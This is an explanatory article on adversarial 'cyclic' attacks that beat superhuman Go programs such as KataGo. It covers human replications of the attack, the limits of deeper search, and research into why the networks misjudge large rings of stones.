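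At move 20 the attacker began a sequence it repeats throughout its games. In one quarter of the board, it builds a group whose only eye space is a two-by-two block of points, known as a square four. This shape is too compact to divide into two eyes, so players normally count the group as dead. Elsewhere the attacker plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves KataGo the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect this makes the later encirclement easier, since KataGo is already strong in the centre and tends not to answer stones the attacker places there.

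From move 74, the attacker used its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's group in the top left, which had looped around and connected to itself. This took more than 100 moves. As late as move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere and lost the group. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance to recover.

Pelrine follows the same plan but plays the rest of the game competently. According to an experienced Go player commenting on the article by Gleave and colleagues, people who reach a winning position almost always leave the program no chance to recover, while the trained attacker often blunders the win away several times before it captures. This is apparently because the particular network it trained against seldom takes advantage of those mistakes. The commenter thinks the attacker has memorised sequences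 that suit KataGo's habits, which makes it more reliable than most people at setting up the ring but less adaptable to other programs.

These are one player's impressions, but Pelrine's review of ten games that the attacker lost supports part of the account. In all ten, the attacker succeeded in luring KataGo, producing a ring or a ring with one stone missing. It missed a capture in four of the games, and in the other six KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. Most of those moves were ones any player with a large lead might make to finish the game safely, so they aren't good evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

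The attacker's training also shows why a human should try to win the capturing race several moves before the capture itself. Wang and colleagues define moves-to-capture as the number of moves between the target's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. In the attacker's earlier attacks, which almost never beat a KataGo that searched deeply, KataGo could usually save the group, or the important part of it, right up to the final move. Successful attacks at 4,096 visits seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least three, which the attacker reached regularly only towards the end of its training.

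Wu gave similar advice in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. He wrote that newer KataGo networks had improved mainly in positions close to the capture, so an attacker could probably still beat them by dooming the ring long before capturing it. For this reason, Pelrine gave his surrounding groups many liberties in his July 2024 game.

### Why a person would see the danger

Pelrine told the Financial Times that a human would find the encirclement "quite easy to spot". A human player can become suspicious without calculating the race. When the opponent cuts a large group off from its neighbours, an experienced player checks whether it has two eyes or a way out. If it has neither, the player makes a defensive move, which gives up very little when the lead is over 100 points.

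The attack also gives its target a lot of time to respond. In the trained attacker's game, White spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring. Pelrine judged that any human of KataGo's usual strength would easily have found the saving moves, and that even someone who had played for a few months or less might have.

He already knew where the danger was when he made that judgement, and hindsight makes a losing move look more obvious. But the trained attacker's low rank on KGS suggests he was right. If its human opponents had missed the danger as consistently as KataGo does, it would have ranked far higher.

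## The record of human wins

Pelrine played nearly all the published games in which a person beat a strong Go program by encirclement. Other people have reported wins, but mostly without a name, a date or a game record. The evidence on how well humans can use the method therefore comes largely from one player.

### Who Pelrine is

Newspapers accurately called Pelrine an amateur, but in Go the word covers everyone who isn't a professional, from beginners to very strong players. The Financial Times, which broke the story in February 2023, placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the American ratings database put him at 6 dan when he was active, which is about 35 ranks above a beginner. The two descriptions agree if 7 dan is the top amateur rank.

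He also helped to write the research, so few people knew the weakness as well as he did when he played. Wang and colleagues call him their "resident Go expert" and give his affiliations as FAR AI, McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He analysed the trained attacker's strategy, worked on the tests of deeper search and the study of KataGo's network, and reproduced the attack by hand. He later co-advised the project that tested repairs.

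Pelrine, as an author, has an interest in the result. But the researchers published game records that anyone can replay, and he played his longest series on a public server against a bot that his team didn't run.

### The first games

That bot was JBXKata005, which used a customised version of KataGo. It held 9 dan, the highest rank on KGS, and was the strongest bot available to play there at the time. FAR AI says Pelrine played under the server's standard conditions for humans. A 6-dan amateur would normally take handicap stones against a program like this, but after the even games Pelrine gave the bot three, five and nine stones, and won every time.

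These are Pelrine's published results, including the later ones:

| Date | Program | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | JBXKata005, even games | not reported | won 14 of 15 |
| 2022–23 | JBXKata005 with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | not reported | won at each handicap |
| 2022–23 | KataGo, tournament network | 100,000 | one win; number of attempts not reported |
| 2022–23 | Leela Zero | 100,000 | one win; number of attempts not reported |
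| 2022–23 | Leela Zero | 4,096 | won 6 of 9 |
| March 2024 | KataGo, December 2023 network | no search | won by a different trick, after failed attempts |
| 2024 | KataGo, December 2023 network | 256 and 512 | several failed attempts with the same trick |
| May 2024 | KataGo, December 2023 network | 512 | won after more than 20 attempts |
| July 2024 | KataGo, December 2023 network | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
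| by 2024 | Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | one win; number of attempts not reported |

If Pelrine's fifteen games against JBXKata005 are a fair sample, his true win rate was at least 68 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which rules out luck as the explanation. The nine games against Leela Zero give a less precise estimate, because his six wins are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent.

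Even so, Pelrine's result against Leela Zero is impressive next to the trained attacker's 8 wins in 132 games. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits against the attacker and 4,096 in the nine games against Pelrine. But his result suggests that he understood a general method and could adjust it to a new opponent.

KataGo played two of the games at 100,000 visits. In an online discussion that Wu joined, a newcomer to Go asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened KataGo, since the trained attacker had beaten one that searched ten million visits. Another reader replied that 100,000 visits is still far above human level. It is nearly 800 times the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network overtakes the best humans. The two games show that a person can beat such a program, but we can't tell how often without the number of attempts.

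In mid-December 2022, KataGo's training began to include some positions with rings. A 3-dan player in RobertJasiek's forum thread supposed that the KataGo bots on KGS had not yet received the improved networks. If he was right, the 14 wins were against versions of KataGo without this training.

Pelrine's opponent also couldn't learn from its losses. A human professional who lost a large ring twice would look out for it in the third game. Nobody has published a series of games between a person using this method and a program that updated itself after each loss, so the score of 14 out of 15 doesn't show how well the method would work against one.

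### What the newspapers reported

Other outlets soon repeated the Financial Times story. Engadget and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* both reported that Pelrine had beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games, but left out that his opponent in those games was a customised bot on a Go server. RobertJasiek started his thread partly because he couldn't tell from the news which program had lost.

The accounts also differ on how much help Pelrine had. VICE wrote that he won "by using suggestions from another computer program", which could imply that a computer was advising him as he played. According to FAR AI, he had only studied the attacker's game records beforehand. Neither VICE nor Engadget mentioned that he was one of the researchers.

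The Financial Times described the flaw as "previously unknown", although Wu had already known that Go programs misjudged rings.

Some readers doubted that the win should count as a human one. In the discussion with Wu, one commenter compared it to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. At some point, the commenter argued, "it's no longer you playing". Another replied that he would study Carlsen's games with a computer before a match and play any refutation it found.

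Pelrine's games show that a human can carry out the attack once a machine has found it. He had prepared with a computer, as strong players do, but he chose every move himself, against opponents whose replies he couldn't look up. The games are not evidence that a human would have found the attack unaided. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their attacking program did.

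### Wins over a retrained KataGo

By the end of 2023, KataGo had been learning from ring positions for a year. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network three times after studying three newly trained attackers, each with a different attack.

Pelrine's first win, on 10 March 2024, used what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack rather than encirclement. One of the new attackers had learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. After the opponent captures them, the rule against repeating a position prevents KataGo from taking one stone back, and a group that should have died survives. In some early attempts, KataGo made this mistake, but Pelrine was too far behind for it to matter. In the game he won, he prepared three places where KataGo might make the mistake, and it did so in two of them.

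KataGo was playing without search in that game. Pelrine's several attempts at 256 and 512 visits all failed because KataGo never offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the trick works only if KataGo rates the area highly enough to play there but doesn't read far enough ahead to find what happens next. A human can't easily control that, whereas with a ring the human only has to settle the capturing race earlier.

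Pelrine's encirclement win on 19 May was against KataGo at 512 visits and took more than 20 attempts. He was copying an attacker with an elaborate arrangement of stones inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues think the same approach could work at higher settings, because KataGo made the same decisive mistake in that position with 4,096 visits. This is fair evidence about the last step of one game, but it doesn't show whether KataGo would have let the game reach that position with more search.

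On 4 July Pelrine did win at 4,096 visits, using an attack with a much larger ring, and this time he needed only three attempts. The researchers conclude that a large ring is much easier for a human to learn and probably easier to play. They are likely right, since making a ring bigger is a simple aim. But by then he had also played this network more than 20 times, and the practice may have helped.

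The attacker that Pelrine copied in July had trained against the newer May 2024 network, but he played the December 2023 network so that the researchers could compare the difficulty of the two attacks. As a result, there is no published human win against the May 2024 network. His results suggest that retraining made KataGo much harder for a person to beat, although one win in more than 20 attempts and one in three are too few to measure how much harder.

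### A win over a different kind of network

Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. Pelrine beat it by encirclement at 65,536 visits, and they describe this as the easiest of the attacks he replicated. He copied a shape for the inside group from an earlier attacker's games and made sure his surrounding groups had plenty of liberties.

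At that setting, the program was only about as strong as the best humans, with an estimated rating of 3,848. It still reached ninth place on KGS after 1,000 ranked games, in many of which it gave its opponents handicap stones.

The researchers also paid two professionals to play it. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, lost his only game, in which each side had 90 minutes plus overtime. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played two faster games. He won the first with the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that KataGo had once handled poorly. The researchers asked him to avoid that opening in the second game, and he lost.

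The professionals won one game out of three, using a known weakness. Pelrine, an amateur, won by using another weakness. His published win doesn't make him the stronger player, and nobody can compare his success rate with theirs without knowing how many attempts he made.

### No published encirclements since 2024

The July 2024 game is the latest dated win by encirclement on record, and no documented cases are known from 2025 or 2026. This may be because newer networks resist the attack or because people have stopped publishing attempts.

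In 2026, Shin Jin-seo, one of the strongest professionals in the game's history, beat KataGo in two games out of three. He had two handicap stones in his favour, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move. He doesn't appear to have used encirclement or a similar trick, so his result helps measure how far KataGo is ahead of a top professional in ordinary play but doesn't show whether encirclement still works.

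### Other people's wins

Wang and colleagues say that other people have independently used the cyclic attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. They don't name the players or give ranks, dates, settings or scores.

The claim is believable. Pelrine's own games cover two of the five programs, and Wu found that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo badly misjudged rings in test positions. But without game records nobody can tell whether these players beat the programs at full strength, or how many games they lost first.

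The evidence on Golaxy, another Chinese program, is weaker. Tseng and colleagues include it among the programs that the attack works against, but describe no games. In the discussion with Wu, a member of the research team mentioned a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy all misjudge positions with rings, which the team had not confirmed at the time. Even if the video is accurate, misjudging a prepared position doesn't amount to losing a game, because an opponent still has to reach such a position from an empty board, and the program may choose moves that don't lead there.

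The person who posted the video also appears to have repeated the attack by hand against several versions of KataGo, in nine-stone handicap games. If so, this would be the closest independent match to Pelrine's most striking win. The research team did not give the player's name or rank.

### How strong does the player have to be?

VICE wrote that "even intermediate players" could exploit the flaw, and Engadget wrote that a decent amateur could. Gleave and colleagues write that the strategy is simple enough to teach to a human, who can then beat the programs unaided. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is more cautious and says its readers probably couldn't beat the programs this way themselves.

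The only documented player, Pelrine, is a 6-dan amateur, so the published games don't show whether weaker players can win this way. The most specific report of a weaker player succeeding comes from the 3-dan player in RobertJasiek's thread, who wrote in February 2023 that a 5-kyu player on the Online Go Server had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. A 5-kyu player is ten ranks below Pelrine and would need about ten handicap stones for an even game against him.

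The 5-kyu report is second-hand, and the forum post doesn't give the network version or number of visits. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the Online Go Server thread it links to, someone congratulates a player on a win and asks whether they had tried it "against more visits", which suggests that KataGo was set to a low number of visits. Other replies are jokes, including one from someone posing as a child under ten who had beaten KataGo on a 9-by-9 board. The report may well be true, but it isn't evidence that a 5-kyu player can beat KataGo when it searches deeply.

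Two other facts don't establish that weaker players have beaten KataGo. Tony Wang, a Go novice on the research team, won all his published games against the trained attackers, not KataGo. He beat the passing attacker by 253.5 and 314.5 points. Wu, who gives his rank in the forum as "maybe 2d", independently confirmed KataGo's weakness, but Wang and colleagues don't say that Wu did so by winning a game.

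A player somewhat below 6 dan could perhaps still succeed, since the trained attacker is weak at Go in general and Pelrine's encirclement in the nine-stone game had holes. But a weaker human would lack the attacker's practice and its access to KataGo's network, and have to make up for both with ordinary Go skill.

Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was not very difficult to learn, but he was a 6-dan player who had spent months with the attacker's games. Nobody has published a trial that tests how difficult it is for others, by giving players of different ranks the same lesson and then having them play a fixed number of games against the same program.

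## Whether deeper search prevents the blunder

Pelrine beat KataGo while it searched 100,000 visits per move, so reading far beyond human ability did not save the ring. A longer search might still have saved it, because a search that reaches the capture no longer depends on the network's judgement.

### KataGo's estimates during an attacked game

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's estimate of its winning chances in games against the trained attacker. In the games KataGo lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. By then it was usually too late to save the ring.

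They also measured the error in these estimates with cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to the eventual winner. The penalty is 0.69 if the program rates a game as even, whoever wins, and 4.6 if it gives itself a 99 per cent chance and loses. In the lost games, KataGo's average penalty at 4,096 visits was well above its usual level in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. That doesn't mean its estimates became accurate 40 moves before the ring was lost, since these games often continue long after that.

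Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. In one randomly chosen game, it changed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, and then settled on a loss. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

### How the search inherits the error

Averaging the value network's estimates cancels out random errors, but not an error that all the estimates share. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in ten thousand similar positions, the average of those ratings will be wrong too.

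The estimates also affect which moves the search examines. At its own turns in the tree, KataGo uses the same formula as the attacker and follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

The first term is the move's average value, and the rest is an exploration bonus, scaled by α. The bonus grows with P(c), the policy network's probability for the move (its "prior"), and shrinks as the search visits that move more often. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest result.

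An untried move has no average yet, so KataGo provisionally uses the average for the current position minus β · √T, where T is the combined prior of the moves it has already tried and β is another constant.

For example, suppose only one move saves the ring, and the network gives it a prior of 0.001 because the ring looks safe. KataGo favours a move elsewhere, with a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.99. If β is 0.27, the saving move's provisional value is 0.99 − 0.27 × √0.6, or about 0.78. Let α be 1, and suppose that every visit so far has gone to the favoured move. The search will then try the saving move for the first time after N visits, when, approximately,

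0.78 + 0.001 × √N > 0.99 + 0.6 / √N.

This happens when √N reaches about 213, after roughly 45,300 visits. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real game, but they show how strongly the delay depends on the prior:

| Prior of the saving move | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 550 |
| 0.001 | about 45,300 |
| 0.0001 | about 4.4 million |

If the prior is divided by ten, the search takes 80 to 100 times as long to try the move, because the bonus grows only with the square root of N. KataGo uses a more elaborate rule. In the match settings that Tseng and colleagues list, α starts at 1.0 and increases with the logarithm of the number of visits, so KataGo would try the move somewhat sooner than in this example.

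Trying the saving move once isn't enough to make KataGo play it. The network already rates KataGo as winning, so it will probably give the position after the saving move a value of about 0.99 too. When two moves have equal values, the search divides its visits between them in proportion to their priors, so the saving move gets about one visit for every 600 that go to the favoured one. KataGo will keep choosing the favoured move until its search finds that the move loses.

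The search has to get close to the capture many times to detect the blunder. After 45,000 visits with an average value of 0.99, another 2,500 visits that each return 0.05 lower the average only to 0.94.

A capture is also harder for the search to find when it is more moves away. Suppose that, at each step towards the capture, the search sends one visit in five to the right move. Then one visit in 15,625 will follow a six-move sequence to the end, and one in 390,625 will follow an eight-move sequence. A real search does better than this because it sends more visits to a strong line, but only after it has found that line.

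### Matches at one million and ten million visits

Wang and colleagues' attacker won 97.3 per cent of its games against the 2022 KataGo network when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. They then tested it against the same network at higher visit counts. Still searching only 600 visits per move itself, the attacker won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched one million and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million.

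With 50 games at each setting, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the win rate are about 69 to 91 per cent at one million visits and 58 to 84 per cent at ten million. The difference between these two results could therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3 per cent is too large to be.

To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. This handicapped KataGo slightly, because more threads tend to make a program weaker for a given number of visits. KataGo might have done better with ten million visits on a single thread.

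*Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight of the games played at ten million visits. The attacker won six, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, written by a Go player, calls the games shocking because KataGo reached positions that a weak human could easily have won, and then lost.

Extra search helps KataGo much less against the attacker than it normally does. By the ratings given earlier, KataGo at 4,096 visits should beat a copy of itself with an eighth as many in about 97 per cent of games. Against the attacker, its win rate rose only from 3 to 28 per cent when its visits were increased about 2,400-fold.

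Tseng and colleagues propose using this kind of comparison to test whether a program can correct its own mistakes given more time. The repaired networks they tested also needed more search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat themselves.

Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo would need over a week to play its half of a 350-move game. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits when it beat its four professional opponents. Ten million visits per move is therefore not a practical defence for ordinary players, and KataGo still loses most of the games with that much search.

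### Why the attacker won less often

Deeper search may not have improved KataGo's judgement of rings as much as the attacker's falling win rate suggests. Wang and colleagues name three other possible causes of the fall. The attacker predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more. The attacker had also trained against KataGo at no more than 131,072 visits, so it was unfamiliar with how KataGo plays at millions of visits. And KataGo may build fewer rings when it searches deeply, without judging them any better.

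The attacker certainly lost some games because it predicted KataGo's moves badly. Pelrine studied the attacker's nine losses at one million visits and found that in five of them it had trapped a ring and reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of those five games and had the attacker's search simulate KataGo's search as well as its network. The attacker then found the right move in all five. Simulating ten visits was enough in two of the positions, and the other three needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000.

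With those five wins, the attacker would have scored 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent. Much of the decline at one million visits may therefore come from the attacker's mistakes. KataGo still had to exploit those mistakes, and its deeper search may have helped.

### Testing the same positions with more search

To remove these complications, the researchers took positions from games KataGo had lost and had it search each one for longer. The ring was already on the board, so the attacker's predictions and KataGo's tendency to build rings no longer mattered.

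The first ten positions came from games at 1,600 visits. KataGo's opponent was an older version of the attacker, whose training had included nothing above 256 visits. An expert player on the team chose the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. He looked for positions where the good and bad moves were fairly decisive, since players can often postpone a crisis with a threat that demands an answer and changes nothing else. The researchers then recorded which move KataGo ranked first at each level of search:

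| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is good evidence that search improves KataGo's evaluation of rings, and a patient user can run 500,000 visits. The improvement isn't perfectly steady, since in one position KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits but an inconclusive one at 100,000.

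The eight successes don't mean that KataGo would survive eight attacks out of ten at this setting, because the sample is small, a person chose the positions for their clarity, and the attacker had little experience against search. The expert also had to judge for himself which moves won.

A different kind of search could, in principle, check such judgements. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that solve local problems exactly, such as whether a group can live, whereas KataGo estimates the answer. The programs identify which part of the board matters during the search, which previously required human knowledge of Go. The study analyses 83 solved problems on full-size boards. A fight around a ring would probably be harder to solve than most of these, because it can involve several large groups and much of the board.

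### How far ahead the capture lies

The final attacker had trained against much deeper search, and its traps seem to take longer to close. The researchers randomly sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits and 25 of the older attacker's wins at 1,600 visits, then replaced one game with an unusually complicated ko. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win to the capture, assuming the fastest possible capture but including any delaying moves KataGo actually played.

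The average was 6.36 moves in games with less search and 8.36 in games with more. If the two kinds of game were alike, a difference this large would arise about 1.4 per cent of the time (p = 0.014). Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker learned to prefer positions where the capture is further ahead.

The comparison changes both the attacker and the amount of search, so it can't separate their effects. It also includes only games that the attacker won. Deep search probably defeats the shortest traps, which would raise the average among the remaining wins even if the attacker had learned nothing new. This bias could matter more than the researchers suggest; they think it can't be large because the attacker wins so often. In the 1,600-visit sample, six games had a gap of only three moves, while no game in the other sample had a gap below five. Leaving out those six raises the lower average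 to about 7.4, which accounts for half the difference.

The six short traps also show how poorly a selective search can handle a simple threat. In each, KataGo makes the losing move, the attacker answers, KataGo moves once more and the attacker captures the ring. When the researchers tested these positions with more search, KataGo still chose a losing move in all six at 5,000 visits. It found a winning move in two at 50,000 visits, in four at 250,000 and in five at 500,000. In the remaining position, it still failed at one million visits but found a winning move at 2.5 million.

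Those results came from short traps. For a harder test, the researchers picked five games at random from those the attacker had won at one million visits, and again found the last position in each where KataGo could still win. Even with one billion visits per position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The results from the two sets of positions are consistent, given how the positions were selected. The ten came from games in which 1,600 visits had failed, so more search had plenty of room to help. The five came from games in which one million visits had already failed, against an attacker with much more practice at beating deep searches. Five failures out of five suggest that a billion visits would fail in at least about half of such positions. They don't show how often KataGo would lose whole games at that setting, because it might play differently long before reaching such a position.

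An unlimited search would read every line to the end and never make a mistake, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions. At the speed consumer hardware reached in the ten-million-visit games, a billion visits would take more than four days per move. Wang and colleagues conclude that more search is worthwhile because it corrects many of KataGo's blunders, but that search alone can't remove the weakness without a huge advance in hardware.

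## Why the programs misjudge a ring of stones

Deeper search often fails because it relies on a network that rates a doomed ring as safe. Researchers have blamed this error on a faulty way of counting liberties, on the type of neural network that Go programs use, and on a shortage of rings in the games the programs learn from. All three explanations can be true, and Wu, KataGo's creator, combined them in his account.

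### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu explained his theory in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer computes new values for a point on the board from the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information moves one point per layer and needs many layers to get round a large group. Wu compares this to a "game of telephone".

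He thinks the network learns to pass running totals of liberties along the stones of a group. Suppose four stones in a row have 2, 1, 0 and 3 liberties. The second stone receives a total of 2 from its left and 3 from its right, adds its own 1, and gets 6, which is correct. The other three stones also get 6. The method works for branching groups too, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

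In a ring, each liberty can reach a stone from both directions, and the totals can keep going round. Take a ring of 24 stones with six evenly spaced liberties. At each step, a stone's total takes in one more stone on either side:

| Steps | Stones included, with repeats | Liberties counted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | about 3 |
| 12 | 25 | about 6 |
| 24 | 49 | about 12 |
| 36 | 73 | about 18 |

If the inside group has eight liberties, this ring will lose the capturing race, but a network that counts 18 liberties for the ring will rate it as safe. A real network is much more complex than this example, since it learns each layer separately and may not store totals in this form.

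To count correctly, the network would need to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited. Such code works when the points form a tree but fails when they form a loop.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause this problem, because a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape and such rings are extremely common in training. Wu thought large rings were so rare that the network gained too little from learning a more complicated method. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason for the weakness, even if he had some of the details wrong.

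### Breaking the ring

Wu took many positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them to break the ring while keeping the inside group surrounded. The misjudgement went away, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inside group.

The explainer's author had doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems involving groups with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo could handle interior liberties when there was no large loop, so the loop had to be what mattered.

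Wang and colleagues found the same effect with even smaller edits. In one hand-made position, they broke the ring by swapping the colours of the marked stones. The swap didn't change the score, the best next moves, or any stone's liberties or life-or-death status, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards completely differently.

These edits are strong evidence that the loop triggers the error, but they don't show that the network is adding up liberties. KataGo also misjudged some groups that were one stone short of a full ring. If it were counting liberties only along solidly connected stones, it should have judged these groups correctly. The network may treat the two ends as already joined, which is usually sensible because their owner can often connect them.

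KataGo's input also complicates the theory that the network miscounts liberties, because it marks every chain with exactly one, two or three of them. The network therefore doesn't need to count when a solid ring is close to capture, yet its estimate often stays high until the last moment. The marks don't always show that a ring is in danger, since a ring may consist of several chains, which are marked separately, and three liberties can be enough to win some races. Still, the network may be making a broader mistake about the ring's safety than miscounting its liberties.

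### Inside KataGo's network

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues ran the network without search and compared its activations on positions with and without a ring. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer. A layer in this network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

They studied three pairs of positions in which a tiny change completed or broke the ring. One pair was hand-made, one came from a team member's game against KataGo, and one was adapted from a game by the trained attacker. The ring was dead in the first two pairs and alive in the third. As a control, they added a pair in which the ring was already broken and the change did not affect it.

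The researchers also compared nine versions of KataGo: the 2022 network, four earlier and four later. The two newest had trained on positions with rings. On the same ring position, the newest network's activations resembled the 2022 network's up to about layer 11, then gradually diverged, with a marked difference by layer 16 and a sharper one around layers 21 and 22.

At layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their values changed across the entire board. Layer 25 showed nothing comparable. The researchers labelled the two clearest channels M4 and K15:

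| Comparison at layer 26 | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|
| 2022 network and newest network, same dead ring | strong |
| Dead ring and broken ring, from a real game | strong |
| Dead ring and broken ring, hand-made | strong, with the sign reversed |
| Living ring and incomplete ring | visible but fainter |
| Two positions with the ring already broken | nothing unusual |

Training on rings therefore changes the same channels as breaking a ring does. This links the channels to the weakness but doesn't show that they cause it. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root of the problem, since the networks start to differ several layers earlier.

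The channels might only record the network's evaluation of which player is ahead. That would explain why their values change over the whole board and why, in the researchers' tests, the sign depended on whose turn it was. Breaking a dead ring changes KataGo's evaluation greatly, so such a channel would change too. It would probably change less for a living ring, and hardly at all in the control pair. If this explanation is right, the misjudgement happens earlier in the network, and M4 and K15 only pass on the result.

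A more direct test, called activation patching, would be to copy the values of these channels from the broken-ring position into the ring position and see whether the network's evaluation changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The paper uses a version of the network that sees only the current board, because a record of earlier positions makes altered boards harder to construct. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so a Go experiment would have the same difficulty.

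Chess researchers now also use methods that could help find a counting procedure, if one exists. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses sparse decomposition, which separates the overlapping signals inside a network into features that people can interpret. Earlier chess work used a similar method to recover where the pieces stood.

Progress on Go had been slower when Wu commented in 2023. In the same discussion, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, wrote that finding a rough explanation of the ring attack was "likely not that hard". But Du hadn't looked into the attack, and a group that had worked on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

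### A program without convolutions

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional networks. Wu also tested MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's design, and found that it badly misjudged rings too. If convolution causes the error, a different type of network should avoid it.

Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer. Their network divides the board into squares of two by two points, and at every layer information can pass directly between any two squares rather than only from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method, but trained the new network only on its own games, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from KataGo's.

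They began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 layers and finally 16, using 563 GPU-days in total. They estimated the final program's rating at 3,863 Elo with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. The version that played on KGS had a lower estimate, 3,848, and split its search over 64 threads, which can weaken play. The program won two of three games against professionals, which supports the estimate that it played at about top-human level.

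The transformer program still lost to the cyclic attack. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days. It then won 78 per cent of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against no more than 2,048.

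*Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one of these wins. The attacker completed its inside group by move 49, and the program closed the ring around it at move 248. The program captured the inside group at move 255, which would normally make a ring safe. But the attacker then built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the attacker captured it at move 335.

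As a check, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program with the same method. It was also highly vulnerable to the attacker retrained against the transformer, so the attack didn't depend on something specific to transformers.

The researchers conclude that convolution isn't the cause. Their results show that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but convolution may still make the weakness worse. The small convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust.

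The results also count against the narrowest version of Wu's theory, in which the error comes from passing information between neighbouring points. His broader explanation could still be right, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties without checking whether it had already counted them. Wu had said beforehand that he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would do better.

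In July 2026, the KataGo project announced its first official release to support transformers, describing the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones (KataGo, 2026). It planned to switch its main training to them. The new models may judge rings better for other reasons, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect the change of architecture alone to remove the weakness.

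### Rings on smaller boards

The transformer had only 16 layers, which may have been too few to judge a shape that covers much of the board. Because of this objection, Tseng and colleagues looked at smaller boards, where the task should be easier. The retrained attacker still beat the program regularly on 13 by 13 boards. Against KataGo, the original attacker had won on boards 12 by 12 and larger.

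Attackers may fail on smaller boards simply because they lack room for the inside group, the ring and the outer wall. The program also has fewer reasonable moves to choose from on a small board. One later cyclic attacker started winning on 11 by 11 boards, while another needed at least 15 by 15.

The researchers set up an 11-by-11 position by hand to test the transformer's judgement without requiring an attacker to build the ring. The program misjudged the position even with 512 visits. The error can therefore occur on a board too small for the original attacker to win on, though one position can't show how often it happens.

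A lack of depth also probably doesn't explain KataGo's errors. Information can cross a 12-by-12 board in 11 steps, and the 2022 network had 40 blocks of layers. Double counting could still happen on a small board. In the earlier example, the count for a ring of 12 stones would reach the correct total after about six steps, and later layers could count the same liberties again.

Tseng and colleagues argue that adding a few layers probably wouldn't solve the problem, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would.

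### A network that combines both designs

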